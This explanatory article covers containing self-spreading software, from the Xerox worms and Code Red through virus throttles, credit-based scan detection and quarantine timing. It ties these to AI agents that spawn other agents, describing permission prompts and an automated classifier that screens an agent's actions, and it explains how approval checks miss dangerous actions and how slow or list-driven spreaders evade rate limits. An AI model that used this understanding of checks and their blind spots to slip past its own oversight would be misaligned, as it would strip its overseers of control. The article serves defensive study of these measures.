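# Rate limiting, quarantine and rollback against software that spreads on its own, from computer worms to AI agents

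## What does it mean for software to spread on its own, and what can a defender change?

Self-spreading software starts further copies of itself without a person deciding on each copy. The best-known kind is the computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Automatic updates do something similar with the owners' consent, since one decision by a publisher puts new code on millions of machines. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools in a loop with little or no human input between steps, can start (or "spawn") other agents to share a job. When such a process goes wrong, a defender can slow it down (rate limiting), cut it off from whatever it could spread to (quarantine), or undo what it did (rollback). Much of the theory behind the first two measures comes from research on the worms of the early 2000s.

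The official US definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry, describes a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads through networks. Being self-contained distinguishes a worm from a virus, which, according to the *virus* entry in NIST's glossary, inserts a copy of itself into other programs and runs when they run. That usually happens when a person opens something. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, points out that because worms don't need a person to act, they typically infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than viruses, while cures arrive at about the same pace.

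That definition does not depend on intent. The first programs called worms were useful, though people now use the word almost only for hostile programs, which run on machines without the owners' consent.

### The Xerox worms

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) reports experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network. At night most of them ran only a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines. The name "worm" comes from a "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

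Shoch and Hupp's worm was a computation spread over several machines, with one copy of the program (a "segment") on each. Every segment carried a number specifying how many machines the whole worm should occupy. To recruit another machine, a segment went through the network addresses in ascending order, querying each machine to find out whether it was idle. When an idle machine replied, the segment sent it a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. An Alto had to accept the restart request, so no segment could force its way on. Shoch and Hupp also left the disk driver out of the worm programs so that users would not have to worry about their files. The segments kept sending each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and recruited a replacement.

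One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm took over the machine almost at once, loaded its program, crashed it again, and went on to search for another. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit, so that each new copy died as it started, but they never proved it. They could not tell which machines still had live copies, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

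The worm's developers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet telling every running segment to stop, and all worm activity ceased. But 100 machines around the building were still down, and someone had to walk to each one because nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network.

The worm's size limit applied only to running segments. Each crash opened a vacancy, so a worm meant to occupy a handful of machines could work through every machine in the building without exceeding the limit. A total budget, meaning a cap on copies ever made, would have caught the fault, provided the segments could keep a common count. Shoch and Hupp also found other routes to unwanted growth. If someone briefly disconnected the middle of the network cable, each segment of a two-segment worm treated the other as dead and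 replaced it, leaving two worms on the network once the cable was reconnected.

Shoch and Hupp's remedies were more error checking and a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. In one application, an animation system, a starting worm launched further worms that each gathered three machines of their own, much as an agent spawns other agents. Two decades later, Moore, Shannon and Brown wrote in *Code-Red* that researchers gave up on worms as tools once they saw how serious a malfunction could be. Shoch and Hupp had been more optimistic and called for further research.

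The emergency stop worked because every segment contained code that responded to it. Someone writing a hostile worm has no reason to include such code, so the defender must act from outside the program, as the worm watcher did. An earlier program called Reaper did the same in the 1970s. It moved through the Arpanet (the forerunner of the internet), looking for copies of a self-copying program called Creeper and logging them out.

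### Approval checks and their two errors

An approval check is a test that a process must pass before it may run, copy itself or continue. The Alto's answer to the question "are you idle?" was a primitive one. Checks come in roughly these forms:

- **A signature or health test.** A computer verifies the publisher's cryptographic signature on an update before installing it, or tests whether the machine still works properly afterwards. A valid signature establishes who released the code and leaves open whether the code is safe. Xerox segments ran a health test on themselves: one that kept failing to receive status reports concluded that it was the faulty party and shut itself down.
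- **A person's yes or no.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. By default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, it asked the user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran.
- **An automated policy.** A rule or a program decides, with nobody present. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" passes each action to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones and blocks the latter.

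Any such check can err by passing a harmful process (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false positive). Tightening a given check usually reduces misses but increases false positives.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people miss dangerous commands, in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

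Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may well be more careful with their own code than in a vendor's exercise. The test also measures only misses, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no comparable rate for harmless commands blocked. The closest figure comes from a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal, whether or not it was correct. Still, these limits probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who click "yes" dozens of times a day.

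Human approval also works less well as software spreads, because more copies produce more requests for the same number of reviewers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck once agent sessions run for hours or multiply in parallel. A mistaken approval does more harm here than elsewhere, because the approved copy can make more copies, each with its own chance of getting past review.

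### The growth equation

How fast a worm spreads depends on a few quantities, and a defender can change some of them. The standard example is Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement group, found that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

Code Red picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever it found there. Moore and colleagues describe this kind of spread with an equation from epidemiology:

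di/dt = βi(1 − i), with β = rN/2³²

The symbols mean the following:

- **i** is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far, between 0 and 1.
- **t** is time, so di/dt is the speed at which that fraction grows.
- **β** (beta) is the contact rate: the number of new infections per infected machine per unit of time while nearly all targets are still uninfected.
- **r** is the probe rate, the number of addresses that one infected machine tries per unit of time.
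- **N** is the number of vulnerable machines on the internet.
- **2³²** is the number of possible addresses in the internet's older addressing scheme (IPv4), about 4.3 billion.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derives the same equation, writing K for β. A random probe hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³², so an infected machine that sends r probes per unit of time hits β = rN/2³² vulnerable machines in that time. Only a fraction 1 − i of those are still uninfected, so each infected machine adds β(1 − i) infections per unit of time. Multiplying by the infected fraction i gives the equation.

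Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/β. Later the worm wastes most of its probes on machines that it already holds, and growth levels off. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines have the infection.

For Code Red, Moore and colleagues used N = 360,000 and r = 10 probes a second. The chance that a probe finds a vulnerable machine is 360,000 in 4.3 billion, or about 1 in 12,000, so an infected machine finds one about every 20 minutes. That makes β about 3.0 an hour and the early doubling time about 14 minutes. In the model, a worm that starts from a single machine infects half of all vulnerable machines in a little over four hours.

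The real worm spread more slowly than the calculated 3.0 an hour. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the probes that one site received and got a growth rate of 1.8 an hour, or a doubling time of about 23 minutes. The *Code-Red* study by Moore and colleagues compared its own counts with a curve that grows at 1.6 an hour, doubling about every 26 minutes, even though it had observed a slightly higher probe rate of 11 a second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put the doubling time at 37 minutes. The calculated rate is therefore too high by a factor of nearly two, perhaps more. This is probably due in part to two assumptions that make the calculated spread faster, namely that every probe of a vulnerable machine infects it at once and that nobody patches, disconnects or switches off a machine during the outbreak. The figure of 3.0 an hour is best read as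 the rate the worm could have reached under ideal conditions.

The fourteen-hour figure also calls for caution, because Code Red's author had programmed it to stop at midnight. Its fast spread had begun at about 10:00 UTC, and Staniford and colleagues judged that by midnight it had found most of the machines it was going to find.

The equation describes an average outbreak, but chance also affects how fast a worm spreads. A worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines in its first minutes keeps that lead. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a Code Red-like worm. After four hours, the average outbreak had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines, but the worst 5% of outbreaks had infected about 80% or more. They argued that defenders should plan for an outbreak near the bad end of that range, because a defense that can handle only the average outbreak will fail regularly.

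### What a defender can change

Slowing the worm lowers r and therefore β, so the same spread takes longer. Isolating infected machines gives each copy less time to make others. Reversing repairs the harm through rollback or compensation. Rollback returns a system to a state recorded before the unwanted action. If the action cannot be undone, compensation offsets it with a new action, such as revoking a leaked key.

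Reversing an infection does little by itself to stop the spread. Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed the worm but left the machine vulnerable. On July 19, so many infected machines were sending probes that the worm infected many computers while their owners were still installing the patch.

Patching lowers N, the number of vulnerable machines. Since β depends on the product of r and N, halving N slows the early spread as much as halving the probe rate, r. Code Red provided a rough test of this when the same code began spreading again on August 1. Staniford and colleagues measured a growth rate of 0.7 an hour and inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. The number had surely fallen, but the size of the drop is doubtful, because Moore and colleagues, in the *Code-Red* study, counted about 275,000 infected addresses on that first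 day, roughly three quarters of the July figure. Patching is also too slow to help during an outbreak, because most of the infected machines took sixteen days to lose the vulnerability.

The growth equation has no term for copies that stop. Infected machines stay infected, so for any β above zero the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. In this model, a rate limit only delays the spread. To see how a defender could end an outbreak, we need to count how many new copies each copy makes before somebody stops it.

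That count is the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it is stopped. In the early phase, it equals the contact rate multiplied by the time a copy stays active, so a quarantine's reaction time matters a lot. At the calculated rate of 3.0 an hour, a Code Red copy makes an average of three more copies if it stays active for an hour, but only half a copy if a defender isolates it after ten minutes.

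An outbreak can keep growing only if each copy makes more than 1 new copy on average. Suppose 100 copies are running and each makes an average of 0.8 new ones before it is stopped. The next generation has 80 copies, the one after that has 64, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 copies in all. If the average is 1.2 instead, the tenth generation has more than 600 copies, and the number keeps growing until targets run short. At exactly 1, the outbreak also dies out eventually, but it may take a long time. Because these are averages, an outbreak below 1 can still last a while by chance, and one above 1 can die out within its first few copies.

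A defender can get below 1 by slowing copying, isolating infections earlier, reducing the number of vulnerable targets, or adding an approval check that refuses enough of the copies. These measures all reduce the same number, so a combination of partial measures may succeed where each would fail alone. Earlier work on computer viruses had found such a threshold, which was somewhat reassuring because even limited defenses sufficed below it. Moore and colleagues thought worms had removed most of that reassurance, because the infection rate had risen by orders of magnitude while the rate of treatment had hardly changed.

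## How does rate limiting slow a worm, and what does the delay buy?

A worm that picks addresses at random, as Code Red did, has to try thousands of them for each machine it infects, so an infected machine opens connections to unfamiliar addresses much faster than an ordinary one does. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed a rate limit based on that difference, in a program he called a virus throttle. He observed that an uninfected machine contacts new machines at a fairly low rate and often returns to ones it contacted recently. A limit that applies only to new contacts should therefore hardly affect the user but should slow a worm severely.

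The throttle restricts a machine's outgoing traffic but does not keep a worm out, so it mainly protects people other than the one who installs it. Twycross and Williamson (2003) acknowledged in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* that the approach could look altruistic.

### Working set, delay queue and cutoff

To open a connection, a machine sends a short request to another machine and waits for an answer. Twycross and Williamson's version of the throttle intercepts each request just before the network card transmits it and applies these rules:

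1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses, called the working set (Williamson's 2002 version held four). A request to an address on the list goes out at once.
2. If the address is new but the list has room, the throttle adds the address and sends the request at once.
3. If the address is new and the list is full, the request joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle sends the request at the head of the queue, together with any others waiting for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the oldest address drops out anyway, which leaves room for one new contact.
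5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks every further connection attempt from the machine.

In 2003, Twycross and Williamson added the cutoff at 100 queued requests. They had observed a range of users and found that the queue rarely held more than a handful, so a hundred almost certainly meant that a program was misbehaving. Below the cutoff, a false positive does little harm, because the throttle delays a harmless request instead of discarding it.

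Suppose a machine has been idle for a moment, with four addresses in its working set and one free place. Its user opens a web page that draws on eight new servers. The first request takes the free place and goes out immediately. The other seven join the queue and go out at one per second, so the page takes about seven seconds longer to load. Requests to addresses in the working set still go straight through. The queue peaks at seven, or slightly more if the machine repeats unanswered requests, since the throttle counts each repeat.

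Now suppose the same machine has a worm that tries 200 new addresses a second. One request leaves through the free place. The next hundred fill the queue in half a second, and the machine can then open no more connections. The worm has reached one address, or two if a timed release fell within that half second. At Code Red's ten probes a second, the queue grows by nine a second and fills in about eleven seconds, after about a dozen probes have gone out. A worm that tries only one new address a second never builds up a queue.

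### Tests on real and artificial worms

Twycross and Williamson measured how long the throttle took to cut off an infected Windows 2000 machine in an isolated laboratory. They used Nimda-D, a real worm, and a test worm they had built, whose speed they could set. The test worm could "infect" only machines on which they had already installed it, so it could not escape. They also tested a version of the throttle for the simpler type of traffic that the Slammer worm used.

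| Worm | New connections per second | Time to cutoff | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda-D | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The figures are not entirely consistent. Twycross and Williamson list Nimda at 120 connections a second but elsewhere say it makes about 200. The fastest worms also filled the queue sooner than their stated speeds allow. At 200 requests a second, a hundred requests should take half a second, but the reported time is a fiftieth of a second. Twycross and Williamson don't explain the difference, though an initial burst or many repeated requests might account for it. At 100 connections a second and below, the times match the stated speeds fairly well. Still, the throttle cut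 off every worm tested within six seconds and after at most five connections.

All of these worms were fast, however. The slowest made 20 new connections a second, twice Code Red's rate.

### What a tenfold slowdown is worth

Moore and colleagues judged in *Internet Quarantine* that if every machine ran Williamson's first throttle design, it could slow a worm by up to an order of magnitude without much harm to legitimate traffic, but the worm would still grow exponentially. Code Red's numbers lead to the same estimate. A limit of one new contact a second would cut the worm's ten probes a second to one, and its calculated contact rate from 3.0 to 0.3 an hour. In the growth equation, this raises the early doubling time from about 14 minutes to 2.3 hours, and the time to infect half of the vulnerable machines from a little over four hours to about 42.

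The extra time is valuable because people have to do much of the work of stopping a worm, but it helps only if someone uses it. After eight hours, the unthrottled worm in this model has infected nearly all 360,000 vulnerable machines, while the throttled one has infected about 11. Administrators could plausibly find and disconnect 11 machines, or write a filter that blocks the worm's traffic. Patching everything would probably still take too long. A slower worm also gives an automatic quarantine more time to react.

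The cutoff could stop an outbreak, whereas the throttle Moore and colleagues described only slows connections. With the cutoff, a machine infected by Code Red would send about a dozen probes before losing its ability to open connections. Each probe has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding a vulnerable machine, so the reproduction number would be about 0.001 and the outbreak would die out almost at once. This calculation assumes that every vulnerable machine runs a throttle with the cutoff, that the worm cannot switch it off, and that the worm scans at random. A worm that finds vulnerable machines more easily would infect more of them with the same dozen probes.

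### When only some machines have a throttle

The throttle works on outgoing connections, so a machine without one spreads the worm at full speed, and machines with one can still catch it. Suppose a share p of the vulnerable machines run the throttle, and each of these spreads the worm at a fraction s of its normal speed. The average speed, relative to an outbreak without throttles, is then

(1 − p) + p × s

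If 90% of machines are limited to a tenth of the worm's speed, the average speed is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the original. The worm spreads about five times more slowly, and the 10% of machines without a limit account for more than half of the remaining speed. The table applies the formula to Code Red, starting from one infected machine and using the calculated contact rate of 3.0 an hour.

| Share of machines throttled | Average speed | Slowdown | Infected after eight hours |
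|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | nearly all 360,000 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 times | about 60% |
| 75% | 0.325 | 3.1 times | about 2,500 machines |
| 90% | 0.19 | 5.3 times | about 100 machines |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10 times | about 11 machines |

Partial deployment looks poor when measured by the worm's speed, but much better when measured by the number of machines infected by the end of the first working day, because small differences in an exponential rate compound quickly. If the throttled machines reach the cutoff and stop, s is close to zero and the average speed is the share of machines without a throttle. The spread is then ten times slower at 90% deployment and four times slower at 75%.

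Twycross and Williamson tested partial deployment on a network of 16 Windows machines, infecting one with Nimda and running each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttling 25% or 50% of the machines made little difference. With 75% throttled, the worm had reached only about half the machines in the same time, and it had not reached all of them after more than 70 minutes. With every machine throttled, it did not spread.

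With 75% of the machines throttled, the result is roughly what the formula predicts for machines that stop completely. At 50%, the result is worse than predicted, since the spread should have taken about twice as long. Sixteen machines are too few to show why, and a small network is an unusual setting for Nimda because the worm targets nearby addresses more often. The worm's traffic did fall steadily as more machines were throttled, by about a quarter at 25%, over half at 50%, and about 90% at 75%. That reduction is useful in itself because Nimda's flood of connection requests had brought down routers and firewalls.

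### The cost to ordinary traffic

Hewlett-Packard's own tests found almost no harm to normal use. Researchers who ran the throttle on their machines reported no problems, and the first results from a larger trial, with the throttle on a shared gateway, showed no noticeable slowdown. Twycross and Williamson also ran recordings of the company's internal traffic through a simulated throttle. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle never classified legitimate traffic as a worm. They described these results as preliminary, and a corporate research network may have had few of the programs that cause trouble.

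*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) reports a less favorable result, based on traffic recorded at a medium-sized internet provider. It counts a machine as slowed only if more than five requests were waiting in its queue. By that measure, a simulated throttle needlessly slowed 84 of 404 active machines (about 21%) in a recording from April 2003 and 59 of 451 (about 13%) in one from January 2004. The only harmless machines the throttle cut off completely were five running file-sharing programs, which the paper counts separately.

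The two sets of results are compatible, since a user may not notice or report a wait of several seconds. But some legitimate work involves many new contacts. Schechter and colleagues pointed out that a web page may load ten or more images from different servers, and mail servers and web crawlers regularly contact more than one new machine a second. The queue on such machines can overflow and trigger the cutoff.

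### Charging for failed connections

Schechter and colleagues addressed this by checking whether connections succeed. Most addresses that a scanning worm tries do not answer, while an ordinary program usually has a reason to expect an answer. Each machine starts with ten credits. An attempt to contact a new address uses one credit, and a successful attempt adds two. A machine with no credits cannot contact anyone new.

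If a fraction θ of a machine's attempts succeed, it gains 2θ − 1 credits per attempt on average. A machine that succeeds 70% of the time gains 0.4 credits per attempt and can keep speeding up. A scanner that succeeds 10% of the time loses 0.8 credits per attempt and soon runs out.

Two further rules keep a machine's balance from growing too large or staying at zero. A machine with more than ten credits loses up to a third of them every second, but never drops below ten as a result. Without this rule, a worm that infected a busy web crawler could use all the credits the crawler had accumulated. A machine that has had no credits for four seconds receives one, so a temporary network failure does not lock it out permanently. A scanner that has run out of credits can therefore make about one attempt every four seconds, compared with one a second under the virus throttle.

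The credits are a stopgap until a statistical test determines whether the machine is infected. The test waits up to three seconds before counting an unanswered connection as a failure, and a fast worm could make thousands of attempts in that time. Each machine has a score, starting at 1, that measures how many times more likely its recent results are if it is scanning than if it is behaving normally. Schechter and colleagues assumed that 10% of a scanner's connection attempts succeed, compared with 70% of a normal machine's. Each failure therefore multiplies the score by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The score never falls below 1, so a long record of good behavior before an infection cannot delay the alarm.

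Schechter and colleagues wanted the test to detect at least 99% of scanners and to give a false positive no more than 0.005% of the time, so they set the alarm threshold at 0.99/0.00005 = 19,800. Nine failures in a row bring the score to 19,683, just below the threshold, and the tenth sets off the alarm.

The combined system found 11 of the 12 infected machines in the two recordings, and the virus throttle found 5. The credit rule slowed no harmless machine, but the statistical test raised six false alarms, three for mail servers and three for web browsing during an outage at a remote network. It also flagged 17 file-sharing machines. The comparison is a little unfair to the throttle, because five of the infections were email worms and Hewlett-Packard had a separate throttle for email.

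The two systems differed most on slow scanners. Both stopped the fast worm Code Red II quickly, the throttle after six or seven new contacts and the combined system after ten. For two slower scanners, the combined system again needed ten contacts, but the throttle needed 102 and 526.

### A separate limit for each program

A rate limit on a whole machine puts a worm's connection requests in the same queue as a web browser's. During an infection, the worm's requests take up most of the queue and delay the browser's. Raising the limit to reduce the browser's delay also lets through more of the worm's connections. *Containment of Network Worms via Per-Process Rate-Limiting* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2008) instead gives each running program its own limit.

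Their system monitors 15 features of a program's behavior, including how many new machines it contacts, whether it writes to Windows system folders and whether it arranges to start automatically with the computer. Many legitimate programs do one or two of these things, but few do most of them. A machine-learning classifier combines the features into a suspicion level l between 0 and 1, which the system updates every minute. The limit on new connections per second is then

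t = c + 0.5a − a × l

where c sets how generous the limits are overall and a sets how much suspicion lowers them. Zeng and colleagues chose a = 6.51 and c = 7.32 to keep false positives near 5%. With these values, a program at their average for normal software, 0.3, may make about 8.6 new connections a second. The Storm worm had a suspicion level of 0.95, which gives a limit of about 4.4.

Zeng and colleagues compared three rate-limiting schemes in simulations based on recorded activity from 20 worms, some variants of these and 49 normal programs. With its cutoff set to block about 5% of normal connections, Williamson's throttle blocked 5.56% of them and let through 72.12% of worm connections. A fixed limit of eight connections a second for every program blocked 4.87% of normal connections and let through 20.14% of worm connections. Setting a separate limit for each program blocked 3.24%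 of normal connections and let through 4.15% of worm connections.

The 72% seems at odds with Nimda being stopped in a quarter of a second because the conditions were very different. Zeng and colleagues had to raise the cutoff from 100 to 200 waiting requests to hold false positives near 5%. The worms they studied were also much slower, averaging about six new connections a second.

The 4% figure probably makes the per-process scheme look better than it is. Zeng and colleagues deliberately tested it on variants of worms they had used to train the classifier, and an unfamiliar worm might look less suspicious. The formula also never sets a limit below about four connections a second, even at a suspicion level of 1. A worm that stays under that limit would pass freely and make more connections than Williamson's throttle releases. Monitoring every program also used about 10% of processor capacity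 and 15% of memory on the researchers' modest PC.

### What happened to throttles in practice

In August 2004, a Slashdot thread, *HP Shelves Virus Throttler Program*, reported that Hewlett-Packard had put the throttle aside. One poster blamed incompatibility with Windows, though a forum thread is weak evidence of a company's reasons. HP released the software six months later for its ProLiant servers and BladeSystem machines (Fisher, 2005, *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*). It later adapted the throttle for its ProCurve network switches.

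A throttle in a switch can cover many machines without their owners having to install anything. A worm with enough control of a machine can disable or deceive any defense running on it, and a throttle in the switch avoids this weakness. Schechter and colleagues advised enforcing a quarantine as close to the machine as possible without relying on the machine to quarantine itself. However, a switch handles a machine's combined traffic and cannot use how each program treats the computer's files to tell a worm's connections from a browser's, so it cannot apply limits like those of Zeng and colleagues.

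Microsoft introduced the most widely used limit of this kind in August 2004, with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Windows allowed only ten outgoing connections at a time to be "half-open", meaning requested but not yet completed, and further requests had to wait. Like the credit scheme, the limit mainly slowed machines whose connection attempts failed. Ordinary connections usually complete in a fraction of a second and free their places, but most of a scanning worm's requests go unanswered and hold their places until they time out.

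File-sharing programs' connection attempts also fail often, because many of the users they try to contact have gone offline. People blamed the limit for slow connections, and some installed unofficial patches that altered a Windows system file to raise it. Microsoft dropped the limit in Service Pack 2 for Windows Vista in 2009, and Windows 7 did not have it. Twycross and Williamson had warned that users would soon uninstall a throttle that made their email unacceptably slow. The machines that lose a limit also tend to be those that make the most connections, because their users have the most reason to remove it.

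### Slow worms and worms that follow existing contacts

To avoid detection by the throttle, a worm has to spread slowly. If it makes less than one new contact a second, it never fills the throttle's queue and never triggers the cutoff. Below that rate, a worm that scans at random and has as many potential targets as Code Red had needs at least 42 hours to infect half of them.

That protection depends on most contacts failing to infect a machine. The throttle limits a worm to one contact a second, which is slow only if each infection takes thousands of contacts. If every contact found a vulnerable machine, the number of infected machines could double every second and pass a million in about 20 seconds. Moore and colleagues warned that worms carrying a prepared list of targets might defeat most practical methods of detection and response. The credit scheme would also do little against them,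 because connections to machines on an accurate list succeed. Schechter and colleagues acknowledged that their system was unlikely to detect such worms, or worms that take new targets from the addresses an infected machine has already contacted.

Worms that spread through email or instant messaging can follow existing contacts in this way by using the user's address book or contact list. A throttle still has some effect if the list is long, because only a few entries fit in the working set. Williamson argued in *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks* that a worm is more likely to trigger the throttle when the contact list is larger. The limit therefore most affects the best-connected users, who would otherwise pass a worm to the most people. *Virus throttling instant messaging* supports this with an analysis of real users' contact lists, which found that throttling would greatly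 reduce the effects of such a worm and would be fairly easy to add at the messaging server.

Williamson expected a throttle to contain these worms until antivirus companies had produced a signature, not to stop them. The throttle does not delay a worm that sends itself only to the few people with whom its victim has just been in touch, because those people are already in the working set.

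## How fast must quarantine be to stop a worm?

A throttle slows an infected machine but leaves it on the network. Quarantine cuts the machine off, but only after the infection has been detected, and the worm spreads freely until then. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues calculated what any quarantine system would need to stop a worm, in terms of its reaction time, its blocking method and the networks that take part. They measured reaction time from infection to a working block, including the time needed to warn every participant.

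### Blocking addresses or filtering content

A defender who blocks addresses keeps a list of infected machines and discards all traffic from them. Ordinary network equipment could already do this in 2003, and the defender needs to know only that a machine is infected, not which worm it has. But every newly infected machine must be added to the list, and a false positive cuts off a harmless machine.

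The alternative is to filter content, which means participants inspect traffic for a signature, a string of bytes that identifies the worm, and discard whatever matches. One signature blocks every copy of the worm, whichever machine sends it. However, someone has to produce the signature first, and it may not match a worm that rewrites its own code as it spreads. If every copy were different, each would need its own signature, and filtering content would have no advantage over blocking addresses.

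Moore and colleagues simulated both methods against a worm with Code Red's probe rate and number of targets, assuming at first that every machine on the internet took part. With address blocking, all other machines ignored an infected machine once the reaction time had passed since its infection. With content filtering, every machine blocked the worm once the reaction time had passed since the first infection anywhere.

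Each simulation ran at least 100 times. The worm counted as contained if, in at least 95% of runs, it had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Address blocking contained the worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering did if it was under two hours.

### Why address blocking leaves less time

With address blocking, the delay starts afresh for every infected machine. A machine that defenders isolate after a time T makes about βT new copies first, and this reproduction number has to stay below 1:

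βT < 1, or T < 1/β

At Code Red's calculated contact rate of 3.0 an hour, the limit is 20 minutes, the same as the threshold in the simulation. At the growth rates researchers measured in the real outbreak, 1.6 to 1.8 an hour, the limit would have been 33 to 38 minutes.

Missing the limit by a little is costly. Suppose the worm eventually infects a fraction z of the vulnerable machines, and each of these makes βT successful contacts with vulnerable machines chosen at random. An average machine then receives βTz contacts, and the chance that it receives none is e^(−βTz). Only those machines escape, so

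z = 1 − e^(−βTz)

For Code Red, a reaction time of 30 minutes gives βT = 1.5 and an eventual infection level of about 58%. An hour gives 94%, and two hours more than 99%. The simulation shows a similar pattern: infection rises steeply between reaction times of 20 and 30 minutes, and at two hours it is complete within a day. Moore and colleagues wrote that any reaction time above 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine. That seems too strong, because isolated machines stop spreading the worm, so the outbreak can run out of active copies before it reaches every machine.

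Content filtering has a single delay, T, for the whole outbreak. A worm that starts on one machine infects roughly e^(βT) machines before the filters start, and then stops spreading. It can pass through many generations and still have infected only 1% of the 360,000 machines, or 3,600. An average outbreak takes ln(3,600)/β, or about 2.7 hours, to infect that many. The simulated limit is shorter, at two hours, because it also has to cover outbreaks whose early probes happen to find vulnerable machines quickly.

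A worm that spreads twice as fast halves the permitted time for both methods. The table compares the simulated limits with 1/β. The limits at Code Red's speed are for holding infections to 1%, and those at 100 probes a second are for holding them to 10%. For the fastest worm, Moore and colleagues gave a limit only for content filtering.

| Probes per second | Contact rate per hour | 1/β | Address blocking, simulated | Content filtering, simulated |
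|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | 3.0 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 30 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 seconds | not given | 2 minutes |

The three-minute figure for address blocking at 100 probes a second is higher than the formula allows, even with the looser 10% target. It may be a rough reading from a graph with a logarithmic scale.

The same formula shows how much a throttle helps quarantine. Slowing the worm by a factor of k reduces its contact rate to β/k, so the limit on the reaction time becomes

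T < k/β

If a throttle cuts a worm's contact rate by a factor of k, defenders have k times as long to isolate each machine. If a throttle held Code Red to one new contact a second instead of ten, they would have 200 minutes instead of 20. A person could plausibly investigate an alarm in 200 minutes, but would struggle to do so in 20 with dozens of alarms arriving together.

### When some networks do not take part

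These limits all assume that every path between an infected machine and a vulnerable one is blocked. To test more realistic cases, Moore and colleagues built a model of the internet from a routing table recorded on the day of the Code Red outbreak. The model contained 11,582 separately run networks and 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected. They used content filtering with a two-hour reaction time, which had been fast enough when every path was blocked.

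When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their edges, the worm still reached over a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better because these providers carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines. The worm infected a minority of the machines when the 20 largest providers used filters, and less than 5% when the 40 largest did.

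Even filters at the 100 largest providers could not contain faster worms. They covered 98.9% of the paths, but a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. On average, about one of those 100 probes gets through each second on the remaining 1.1% of paths. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every two hours, or eleven times in a day. The simulated worm spread even faster, perhaps because the unblocked paths were concentrated within particular networks.

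Reacting faster therefore helps only up to a point, because once the filters are running, infections continue at a rate set by the paths the filters miss. Moore and colleagues concluded that quarantine would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths, which they thought would be very hard to arrange.

### Slammer

Slammer appeared in January 2003 and spread far too fast for a defense that took minutes to respond. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had released a patch for about six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. It carried no code intended to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks and caused disruption, including canceled flights and failed cash machines.

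Slammer spread quickly because it didn't need to wait for replies. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red spent most of its time waiting for answers to its connection requests. Early in the Slammer outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second each, 400 times the rate that Moore and colleagues had used for Code Red.

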